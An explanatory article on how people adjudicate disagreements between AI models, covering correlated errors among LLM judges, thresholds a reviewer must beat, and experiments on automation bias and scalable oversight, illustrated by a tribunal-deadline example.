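# Human adjudication of disagreements among AI models: how reliable the reviewer is and how automation bias affects the ruling

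## What is a person asked to do when AI models disagree?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer the same question differently. In human adjudication, a person called the reviewer decides which answer should stand. The question the models disagree on is called a disputed item. Many reviewers are non-specialists, with no training in the item's subject. Evidence on how well they decide comes mainly from experiments on people taking advice, from other people in earlier studies and from machines in later ones.

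In an invented case under real law, an employer in Leeds dismisses a warehouse worker without notice on 12 October 2026, after six years in the job. She wants to claim unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal and asks two chatbots for the last day she can start the process. One gives 11 January 2027 (three months less a day) and the other 11 April 2027 (six months less a day).

The two answers look equally good to her. Each is fluent, states a rule and does the arithmetic correctly. She knows the facts of her case better than either model does, but she does not know employment law, so she is unaware that the limit changed eleven days before her dismissal. Acas, the public body that handles the first step of such claims, gives the limit on its website as three months less a day for most problems that happened before 1 October 2026, and six months less a day for most that happened on or after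 that date. The April answer is therefore right. The January answer uses the old limit, which Acas notes in its summary of the new law may still apply to problems that started earlier.

So she can settle the matter with one visit to an official website, if she thinks to check and reads the dates carefully. Checking gets harder if she also wants to claim for breach of contract, for example over unpaid notice. According to one web page from the law firm Thompsons Solicitors, the time limit for contract claims stays at three months, but according to another, *Employment Tribunal Time Limits to Increase*, the longer limit covers them. An article on Mondaq, a legal briefings site, explains the discrepancy: the Act left some claims out, and the government later published regulations to include them. A non-lawyer who found only the first page would become more confident in the chatbot that was wrong.

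She can notify Acas before the earlier date without working out which chatbot is right, and doing so also pauses the time limit while conciliation runs. Acting by January when she had until April would lose her some time to prepare, but waiting until April could lose her the claim if the limit ran out in January, because tribunals enforce the limits strictly in most cases. Many reviewers don't have this option, because they have to mark one answer as correct.

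### Where the task arises

Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that each have a reference label, the answer counted as correct. Some of those labels are wrong. One low-effort way to look for them is to have a person review the items on which strong models contradict the label or each other. The reviewer sees the question, the existing label and the models' answers, then keeps the label, changes it or throws the item out. A mistake by the reviewer distorts the score of every model tested afterwards.

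Long answers and research reports have no single correct label to match, so developers often grade them with an LLM judge, a model that scores other models' outputs. LLM judges differ in strictness. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, reports scores on a benchmark of 100 research tasks, graded by the strictest of three judge models that the benchmark's creators had tried. If several judges grade one output and split, a developer can take the majority verdict or escalate the item to a person, who reads the output, the grading rubric and the conflicting verdicts. Often the disagreement is about what the rubric means, not about facts.

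Everyday comparison has the least structure, though software companies have begun to add some. Microsoft offers a mode called Model Council in Researcher, the research agent of its Copilot assistant, to customers in an early-access programme. It runs one question through a GPT model and a Claude model at the same time, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary of where they agree, where they differ and what appears in only one of them. According to gauravanand, a separate judge model writes the summary, which covers differences in magnitude, framing and interpretation. The user then picks a report or combines the two.

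Perplexity, an AI search company, launched Model Council on 5 February 2026 for subscribers to its Max plan, according to Analytics Insight's *Perplexity Rolls Out Model Council to Compare AI Answers and Improve Trust*. Three models answer the query. A synthesiser model then resolves conflicts where it can and writes a single answer that still marks where the models diverge, according to CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem*. Microsoft's user gets two reports and a guide to the dispute, whereas Perplexity's user gets a proposed ruling first and has to open the separate responses to question it. In both products, a model has already chosen which differences the person will notice. CIOL also presents agreement between the models as a reason for users to move faster, but this advice is sound only to the extent that the models fail independently, and they have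 many errors in common.

People can also set up a council by hand. Duke University's *Using an AI Council to Improve Reasoning, Verification, and Decision Making* (2026) recommends a structured prompt that assigns several AI roles, such as a skeptic and a citation checker, to one question. It cautions that the council helps organize expertise but does not replace it.

*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examined 153 first-person accounts, posted on Reddit between January 2023 and January 2026, by people who had used an LLM on a legal matter of their own. Fifteen of them (9.8%) described putting the question to several models. One user spoke of making the models "argue with each other" to expose errors and omissions. In 17.3% of the accounts, users described some kind of independent check, whether against another model, an authoritative source or a professional,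 and in 19.6% they took the AI's output to a Reddit community for comment. These figures cover only what people chose to write down. Some users probably checked without saying so, and people with a success to report may be more likely to post, so the study cannot show whether comparing models led anyone to the right answer.

A person who turns to a chatbot because they lack legal expertise can't judge whether its advice is correct. Owens and colleagues argue that such users can instead judge whether the advice looks like it will work, based on how lawyerly, specific and reassuring it is and whether other models say the same. The Leeds worker has two lawyerly, specific answers, but they disagree, so she can't rely on agreement between models.

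### What the models may be disagreeing about

Her case was the simplest kind, in which one model is right and the other wrong. Small changes to the facts produce others.

Suppose the second chatbot had counted six months from the end of her internal appeal, as if the time limit started only when the employer's own procedure ended. According to Acas, it doesn't, so both dates would be wrong, and a reviewer who thought the job was to pick the better chatbot would be certain to pick a wrong date. Two conflicting answers can both be wrong unless the question has only two possible answers, such as yes or no.

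Or suppose she had typed only "I got the sack on 12 October". If her employer told her that day and she then worked four weeks' notice, the time limit runs from the last day of the notice and ends on 8 May 2027. A model that assumed notice and a model that assumed none would give different dates, each correct given its assumption. The right response is to supply the missing fact. On a benchmark, where nobody can ask the question's author what they meant, the right response may be to discard the item.

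The models might also agree on the law but differ in how cautious their advice is. One gives 11 April as the deadline, and the other advises her to treat Christmas as the deadline because people forget things and lose papers when they wait. No official website will settle that disagreement, because the answer depends on how much risk she is willing to take. Some disagreements are only in wording, since "six months less a day" and "by 11:59pm on 11 April" are the same answer.

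Reviewers can go wrong before weighing any evidence by mistaking one kind of disagreement for another. An instruction to choose the correct answer encourages this mistake because it implies that exactly one answer is correct. Most experiments reasonably rely on the same assumption, since they need a known correct answer to score participants.

### How the ruling goes wrong

Three of the terms researchers use describe biases in the reviewer's judgement. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. For example, the worker sees that the Acas website contradicts the January chatbot and concludes that she must have misread the website. Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer or value seen or given. The worker asked the January chatbot first, so she treats April as the date that needs proving. Duke University lists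 reducing this effect among the benefits of a council. Confirmation bias is favouring evidence that fits what one already believes, as when the worker remembers a colleague's three-month deadline from last year, searches for "three months tribunal", and stops at the first page that gives the same deadline.

Two further terms, over-reliance and under-reliance, describe how the decision turned out. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The worker over-relies if she believes the January date, misses it, and abandons a claim that still has three months to run. She under-relies if she dismisses the April date because chatbots make things up. Nobody can tell either error from good judgement without knowing the right answer. Neither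 error requires bias, since a careful person with poor evidence will make both.

The vocabulary of reliance was developed for a person with a single adviser, and it fits a dispute between two models awkwardly. A person who follows the wrong chatbot also rejects the right one, so a single choice counts as over-reliance on one model and under-reliance on the other. Researchers who test people with several AI advisers need a convention for what counts as reliance. In *More Isn't Always Better*, for example, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) counted a person as relying on a panel of AIs when the person followed its majority.

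### Two rates, and why accuracy is not enough

In the usual experiment, called a judge-advisor system, a person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people decide in steps like these and 20 used novices, so the evidence applies more directly to non-specialists than to experts.

From the first and last answers researchers compute two rates, for which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas:

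- The rate of switching to correct advice. Of all the cases in which the person began wrong and the AI was right, it is the share in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Papers call it relative positive AI reliance, or RAIR.
- The rate of keeping a correct answer. Of all the cases in which the person began right and the AI was wrong, it is the share in which the person stood firm. Papers call it relative positive self-reliance, or RSR.

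Both measures leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that such agreement is not evidence of reliance, because the person may have reached the same conclusion alone. *Explain To Decide* (2023) raises the same problem with a cruder measure, the percentage of correct advice that people followed, which does not separate people who recognized good advice from people who already agreed with it. Some studies report only how often people switch their answer, or how far they move a numerical estimate towards the advice. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), these measures describe reliance but do not show whether it was appropriate.

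Counting right answers is not enough to judge a reviewer. Suppose four reviewers each see 100 yes-or-no items on which their first answer conflicts with the AI's advice. The AI is right on 70 of the items, so each reviewer's first answer is right on the other 30. The four might then do as follows.

| Reviewer | Switches to correct advice (of 70) | Keeps own correct answer (of 30) | Final answers right (of 100) |
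|---|---|---|---|
| Switches on half the items, at random | 35 (50%) | 15 (50%) | 50 |
| Switches on 80% of the items, at random | 56 (80%) | 6 (20%) | 62 |
| Always switches | 70 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 70 |
| Looks into each item, with some success | 49 (70%) | 21 (70%) | 70 |

Accuracy climbs from 50 to 70 over the first three rows, although none of these reviewers can tell good advice from bad. It rises because they follow the AI more often and the AI is usually right. An experimenter who tested a new screen design and saw accuracy rise from 50 to 62 might report that it had sharpened people's judgement when it had only made them more compliant. The fourth reviewer does have discernment, but she is only as accurate as the reviewer who always switches. A rule of always taking the AI's answer would have matched her accuracy with no human effort.

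The two rates distinguish these reviewers. Someone who switches at random accepts correct and incorrect advice equally often, so a gap between the rates indicates discernment. The fourth reviewer accepts 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the incorrect advice, a gap of 40 points, while the other three have no gap. Real gaps can be small. Across ten datasets, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people adopted correct opposing advice 34% of the time and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, so they took wrong advice the other 20% of the time, a gap of 14 points. They were generally reluctant to switch.

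Neither rate can be computed for the worker in Leeds, because she had no date in mind before she opened the first chatbot and so had no answer of her own to keep or give up. The simplest measure for a reviewer who starts from nothing uses the cases where exactly one model is right. It compares how often she picks that model with how often she would have been right by always trusting the model that is more accurate overall.

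## How well does disagreement between models point to errors?

Two models disagree whenever exactly one of them is right, so a reviewer can step in. But if both give the same wrong answer, a reviewer who sees only disputed items won't see the mistake. How much this matters depends on how often different models make the same mistakes.

### The case for reviewing only disputes

Because reviewers' time is scarce, some labelling projects focus human review on the items where models disagree. For *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark about finding errors in reasoning about audio, two LLMs annotated each chain of reasoning. People reviewed the chains where the LLMs disagreed and only spot-checked the rest.

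Reviewing the items on which models disagree is a sensible way to find errors if the models err independently. Suppose two such models each get 10% of items wrong. Both will be wrong on only 1% of items, and on some of those they will give different wrong answers. A person who reads the items on which they disagree, about 18% of the total, will see nearly every mistake either model made.

Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, extends the idea to larger groups. If voters choose independently between two possible answers and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine.

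Models from different companies learn from much of the same data, so their errors may not be independent. If the models tend to fail on the same items, their errors are correlated, and the guarantee of Condorcet's jury theorem, which assumes independent voters, no longer holds.

### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent the LLM judges on a panel are of one another. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model labelled 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, an item is a pair of statements, and the judge decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For instance, "The committee met on Tuesday" leaves open whether the committee met twice that week. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible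 of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as right if it gave the most common human label.

To convert the overlap in errors into a number of votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here n_eff is the effective number of independent votes, k is the number of judges, and φ (phi) is the correlation between two judges' errors, averaged over all 36 pairs. Nine judges count as nine votes if their errors are independent (φ = 0) and as one vote if they always err on the same items (φ = 1). On MNLI φ was 0.391, so n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. More judges of the same kind would add little, because n_eff levels off at 1/φ, or about 2.6 votes, as k grows.

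The panel barely beat its best member on MNLI and did worse than that member on the other two datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two chatbot responses.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel's majority right | Best single judge right |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

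A developer can't identify the best judge without some trusted labels, so a panel still protects against choosing a bad one, but the benefit is far smaller than the theorem predicts. When Kohli simulated judges with the same error patterns who voted independently, the majority was right on about 94% of MNLI items. Differences in how hard people found the items explained only about 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%. Rewording the prompt hardly changed the number of effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

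### What the reviewer gets to see

Suppose a developer uses this panel to label the 1,000 MNLI items and has a person review every item on which the nine judges disagree. Kohli's figures imply the following split.

| What the judges did | Items | Does the reviewer see them? |
|---|---|---|
| All gave the right label | 290 | No |
| All gave the same wrong label | 29 | No |
| Split, and the panel's verdict was right | 430 | Yes |
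| Split, and the verdict was wrong but some judge was right | 229 | Yes |
| Split, and no judge was right | 22 | Yes |

The 290 items are reviews the developer hoped to avoid, but the 29 are errors that never reach the reviewer, however skilled, unless someone also audits items the judges agree on. If the judges had been independent, about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, compared with the actual 9.1%.

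On 22 items, all nine judges were wrong and split between the two wrong labels. A reviewer who must pick one of their answers will therefore be wrong too. If she may reject both, she still has to find the right answer herself, which is easy enough when only one label is left but much harder when the question is open-ended.

On the remaining 659 items, at least one judge gave the right answer. The panel's verdict was right on 430 of them, and the reviewer does harm if she overrules it there. The verdict was wrong on the other 229, where she helps only if she sides with a judge who was right. A reviewer who always sides with the larger group leaves the labels almost unchanged.

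A reviewer who reads only the disputed items sees 251 of the panel's 280 errors (90%). But she has to read 681 disputed items to do so, and 681 items chosen at random would have contained about 68% of the errors. If she has less time, she can start with the closest votes, because the panel was wrong on 53% of the items that split five to four and on 21% of those with a single dissenter.

These items are more contested than most benchmark questions. At least 80% of the human annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000, and 36 of the 51 items that every judge got "wrong" were in the third of items on which people disagreed most. Some of the panel's errors are therefore minority readings that many people shared. But ambiguity doesn't explain the correlation between judges, since even on the 179 clear items the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.67 independent votes.

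### Two models, one mistake

Most people who compare chatbots use only two or three. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, which used four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Chance is a low baseline, because even unrelated models are more likely to choose the same wrong option when it is plausible.

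When two models both answer a HELM question incorrectly, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, so someone comparing them would see agreement. In the other 40% of cases, that person would see what looks like an ordinary disagreement, even though neither answer is right.

Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Two strong models are both wrong less often than two weak ones, so their agreement can still be more trustworthy. But when both are wrong, they are more likely to make the same mistake, so comparing their answers is less likely to reveal the error.

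Newer models also appear to share errors more often than chance predicts. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, depending on the Claude model. The rate expected by chance, given each model's habits in choosing wrong options, was 27% to 38%. Each pair had only 12 to 15 joint errors, and the excess for Claude Opus 4.7 could be chance. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that, on all three of its datasets, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on wrong statements more often than chance predicts.

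Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what this does to a two-model check. Two models judge whether claims are true. Among the false claims, the share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. The product p₁p₂ is the share that both models would accept if their errors were independent, and the rest is the share that correlation adds. If each model accepts 20% of false claims, independent models would both accept 4%, so the second would object to four-fifths of the first one's errors. With ρ at 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' text outputs, both accept 8%, and the second objects to only three-fifths.

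Their measured results were worse than this example. They tested 15 open-weight models, and on three of their datasets between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models in a typical pair accepted were false. On a dataset of simple factual statements, the figure stayed below 3%. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of its text. A second model's probe disagreed with only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

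Pairing models from different developers did very little to reduce shared errors. With one kind of probe, it cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A user who asks Claude and Gemini the same question gets little more than one independent opinion, though she may think she has two.

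### Disputes without a right answer

A larger panel is more likely to include a model with the right answer, but every model gets some questions wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems with open-ended answers, all 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). A vote or a reviewer limited to the models' answers therefore can't score above 94.8% on these 330 problems.

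The correlations between pairs of models had suggested a rate of only about 2%. But pairwise figures don't determine how often all the models fail together. For example, suppose models A, B and C answer four equal groups of questions. In one case, all three fail on one group, and each fails alone on a different one of the others. In another, all three succeed on one group, and a different pair fails on each of the others. In both cases, every model is wrong on half the questions and every pair is wrong together on a quarter. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second. To find out how often a panel leaves the reviewer with no right answer, a developer has to count such cases on questions with trusted labels.

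The form of the question also matters. Chen tested models on 130 multiple-choice GPQA questions and found none that every model got wrong. With so many models and only four options, at least one will usually pick the right answer, if only by luck. When Chen removed the options and asked the models to write their own answers, all of them failed on 10 of 79 questions. A panel of five LLM judges graded those answers, so any errors the judges share could make that count wrong.

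Models can all get a question wrong and still disagree. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) counted how often a panel that included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. This never happened on 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition in which the answer is a whole number up to 999. It happened on 3% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. Two models that get a hard mathematics problem wrong rarely arrive at the same number, but they are more likely to pick the same wrong answer from a short list of options.

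On multiple-choice questions, the main risk is that the models agree on a wrong answer, so the reviewer never sees the mistake. On open questions, the risk is more often that the models disagree and are all wrong. The tribunal deadline in Leeds is an open question, since a chatbot that miscounts could give almost any date.

Liu's exact rates may not hold for the best current models. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of GPQA questions, while the best single model in Chen's study got 85% right.

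### When the models agree against the label

All these studies count an answer as wrong if it differs from the reference label, but some labels are wrong. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much wrong labels can distort the results. It compares GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a cheap commercial judge that returns probabilities instead of text, and with other LLM judges. GPT-6 scored 99.7% on the items that 13 other judges all got right, and 9.6% on the 311 items that at least ten of them got wrong. Taken at face value, these scores mean that one of the strongest models available fails on almost exactly the same items as the other judges.

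Then a member of the team re-examined the apparent errors in a sample without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. The sample included 240 answers from HaluEval, a test of whether supplied evidence supports an answer. GPT-6 and JEV were both marked wrong on 26 of them, but on 24 of those the evidence did not support the label. With corrected labels, GPT-6's errors on the 240 answers fell from 32 to 4.

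This supports the benchmark check in which a person reviews items where strong models contradict the existing label. It also suggests that earlier counts of shared errors are somewhat too high, because when two models both answer a mislabelled item correctly, they are counted as making the same mistake. Ding mentions a GPQA question where the listed answer is B but all four models answered D. Bad labels can't explain all shared errors, however, because Gorbett and colleagues found correlated errors on curated statements with almost no labelling noise.

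### What a disagreement is worth

Disagreement remains useful because it can catch errors that a model makes confidently, which the model's own uncertainty would miss. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used a second model to measure how improbable the words in the first model's answer were. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, this score ranked a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. All the models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, so the size of the advantage may differ for current systems.

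*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes developers who used a model to translate software and accepted a translation that was silently wrong. They found the error when they tried a second model to save money and it disagreed with the first on one unit of code. The paper calls agreement weak evidence of correctness and disagreement strong evidence that an item is worth checking.

Disagreement between models may not indicate an error. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models classified texts that people had also classified, and the models disagreed with one another far more on texts that divided the human coders. In the studies with more reliable human coding, the models' agreement with a person fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. A queue of disputed items will therefore include many with no mistake to correct, because the instructions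 are vague or two readings are defensible.

When two models disagree and one has made a real error, it is often easy to guess which one. Li and colleagues also tested GPT-6 and JEV on JudgeBench, 350 pairs of answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics, coding and logic. GPT-6 was the stronger judge by about 15 percentage points. Human adjudication of 69 items on which the two disagreed favoured GPT-6 on 57, JEV on one and neither on 11. Someone who knew only that GPT-6 was the stronger judge could have matched 57 of the 58 rulings that favoured one of the models by always siding with GPT-6.

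## Can a reviewer without subject knowledge tell which model is right?

A reviewer improves the final answers only if she settles more disputes correctly than she would by always siding with the more accurate model. Most of the evidence suggests that non-specialists do not manage this on hard subjects. They do better when they can check an answer against something they understand.

### The score to beat

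Suppose two models answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A gets 80 right, model B gets 70 right, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56 questions (80% × 70%), only A is right on 24 (80% × 30%), only B is right on 14 (20% × 70%), and both are wrong on 6 (20% × 30%). The models therefore disagree on 24 + 14 = 38 questions.

A person who always sides with A is right on 24 of the 38 disputes, or 63%. Final accuracy is 56 + 24 = 80%, the same as A's. A reviewer who rules correctly on 55% of the disputes gets 20.9 of the 38 right, so final accuracy is 56 + 20.9 = 76.9%. She does better than chance, but the result is about three points worse than using A alone. To improve on A, she must be right on more than 63% of the disputes.

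For yes-or-no questions the threshold is:

threshold = ½ + (a − b) / 2D

Here a and b are the two models' accuracies, and D is the share of items on which they disagree. Correlated errors shrink D but leave the 10-point accuracy gap between the models unchanged, so the threshold rises. The right-hand column below uses an error correlation of 0.38, close to the 0.39 that Kohli measured among LLM judges on MNLI.

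| Of 100 yes-or-no questions | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 56 | 63 |
| Only A right | 24 | 17 |
| Only B right | 14 | 7 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 13 |
| Disputed items | 38 | 24 |
| Threshold for the reviewer | 63% | 71% |
| Final accuracy if she is right on 55% of disputes | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| Final accuracy if she is right on every dispute | 94% | 87% |

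With correlated errors, the reviewer has to be better to do any good, and even a perfect reviewer can do less.

When questions have more than two options, the models can also disagree when both are wrong. With four options, independent models that choose among the wrong ones at random will give different wrong answers on four of the six questions that both miss. That brings the total to 42 disputes, and A is right on 57% of them. A reviewer who must pick one of the two models gets those four wrong either way, so she still needs to be right on 63% of the other 38, even though the target across all 42 is lower.

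All this assumes that somebody knows A is the better model. A person who doesn't know could pick one model at random and always follow it, which would give 75% accuracy on average. A reviewer who is right on 55% of disputes beats that by about two percentage points. The Leeds worker has no record of either chatbot's accuracy, so even weak judgement helps her. A developer with test scores has a harder standard to meet, which can be close to perfect accuracy when one model is much stronger. In Li and colleagues' comparison of GPT-6 with JEV, a reviewer would have had to be right on more than 57 of the 58 disputes.

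### An assistant that is right three times in four

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which people judged answers in subjects they mostly did not know. Each person judged one model's answer to a two-option question, so neither experiment had people choose between two models. The baseline was to accept the model's answer every time, which would have scored 75%.

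The first experiment had 192 online participants. Each got four questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. The researchers had put the questions directly to GPT-3.5 beforehand, and they gave each participant three that it had answered correctly and one that it had not. They told participants that the assistant was usually but not always right. Participants gave a first answer with a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. They could not use the web, and they spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

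Their first answers were right 55% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. After talking to the model they were right 71% of the time, a large gain but still significantly below the model's 75%.

They had some ability to tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each person saw one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) gave the right final answer to it. The overall score implies that they were right on about 82% of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got right. Per 100 questions, they corrected about nine of the model's errors and replaced about 13 of its correct answers with wrong ones.

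Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations behind the rescues. In 20, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer, so the person could be right by agreeing with it. In 40, the person noticed the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several lines of questioning, or both. Most of the rest were slips or lucky guesses.

Half of the participants first read two arguments written by GPT-3.5, one for each option, in a one-round version of the longer debates that other researchers have tested. They moved less towards the model's answer. When the model was wrong, they were right more often than people who had not read the arguments, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, and reading the arguments had no significant overall benefit. Only the group without arguments did significantly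 worse than the model alone. Those who read the arguments also gave slightly less accurate probabilities, because they trusted the model less and it was usually right.

Seven minutes without a search engine is a poor test of how well people can check an answer, so the second experiment gave them more time and let them search online. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and paid them $17.50 a question to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The topics were much the same, except that Lojban translation replaced grammar. Participants stated a probability, read GPT-4's written answer, stated a new probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without using AI, and gave a final probability. Half of them also got a list of research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

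People without the list were right 74% of the time, and people with it 73%. The first group's scores had a standard deviation of only four points, and their average was just below GPT-4's own score. This is roughly what we would expect if most people accepted most of GPT-4's answers. A separate group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people in the main experiment. So some people could beat GPT-4 on these questions with a search engine. But because the group was small and not randomly assigned, its results can't show that GPT-4's answers held good researchers back.

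Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. This also happened among the last 39 recruits, who got a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Participants' notes quoted in the conference version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), suggest how this happened. One person found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. A wrong legal answer usually contains many true statements, and each one a reader confirms seems to support the conclusion. Subject experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer, so people who followed the list spent much of their time confirming things that didn't matter.

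Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. Some of it may have a simpler cause, since there may also be misleading material online about the questions that misled GPT-4. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed a randomly assigned group that did the research before seeing any answer. Either way, a non-specialist's confidence after looking something up is weaker evidence than it seems.

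### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported an earlier and more hopeful result. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may know more than their supervisors. With a chatbot's help, one group answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and another answered 100 from QuALITY, a reading test about short stories of about 5,000 words. The QuALITY group had five minutes per question, too little time to read the whole story.

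| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

In both tests, people with the model beat the model alone by about ten points, even when it was prompted with the best method. Each test had only four people, after the researchers removed one from each for doing too well unaided. Unlike a real reviewer, participants also learned the correct answer after every question.

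Bowman and colleagues credited part of the gain to people's cross-examination of the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the MMLU conversations and suggest a simpler explanation, that people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on the questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. A person who works this way can score higher than either she or the model would alone, without ever judging whether the model is right.

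The message counts can't prove this, because hard questions would lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But the strategy could account for the whole gain. If people either know an answer or guess among the four options, they must know about 43% of the answers to score 57% alone. If they use those and accept the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, where it is right 57% of the time, they score 43 + 33 = 76%, close to the actual score of 75%.

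All the models in these experiments are old. Bowman and colleagues used one from 2022, and the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions date from 2023. The more a model knows, the less a person's partial knowledge adds. The person in the example would add about two percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time, and only if she never mistook a guess for knowledge. Many of the rescues in the first experiment came from catching the model in a contradiction, which becomes harder as models become more consistent.

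However, better models don't necessarily raise the threshold for settling disputes, because it depends on how the two models compare. If two independent models are right on 96% and 94% of yes-or-no questions, the better one is right on 61% of their disputes, slightly less than in the first example. But better models dispute few of the easy questions, where a non-specialist might have helped.

### What non-specialists can verify

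Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Many said they check what a chatbot tells them, for example by comparing it with other online resources. Whether that works depends on whether the person can recognize the right answer.

Skilled people from outside each question's field did badly on GPQA, a graduate-level science test from 2023, even with unrestricted use of the web. They spent over 30 minutes on average and were right 34% of the time, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Guessing among the four options would have given 25%, and experts in the field scored 65%.

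Choosing between two models' answers is easier than choosing among four options. Someone who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 34% on four-option questions and 56% when choosing between the right answer and one wrong one. That is about as accurate as the reviewer who lowered accuracy in the first example. The true figure may be lower, since a wrong option that fooled a model is probably more tempting than the average wrong option. GPQA is an extreme case, though, because its questions were written to be hard to answer by searching the web.

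Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3 answer patients' questions from an online health service. Four physicians graded the answers, which the researchers sorted into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 members of the public rated a mixture of these answers and doctors' answers without knowing who had written which. They rated 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers as valid, but also 87% of the low-accuracy ones. They rated 81% of the doctors' answers as valid.

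These people saw one answer at a time. If one of them had to choose between an accurate and an inaccurate answer, and she took the one she thought valid or tossed a coin when she judged both the same, she would pick the accurate one 54% of the time. The physicians could grade an answer "maybe", so many of the low-accuracy answers were doubtful rather than wrong. Choosing between a sound answer and a clear error could be easier.
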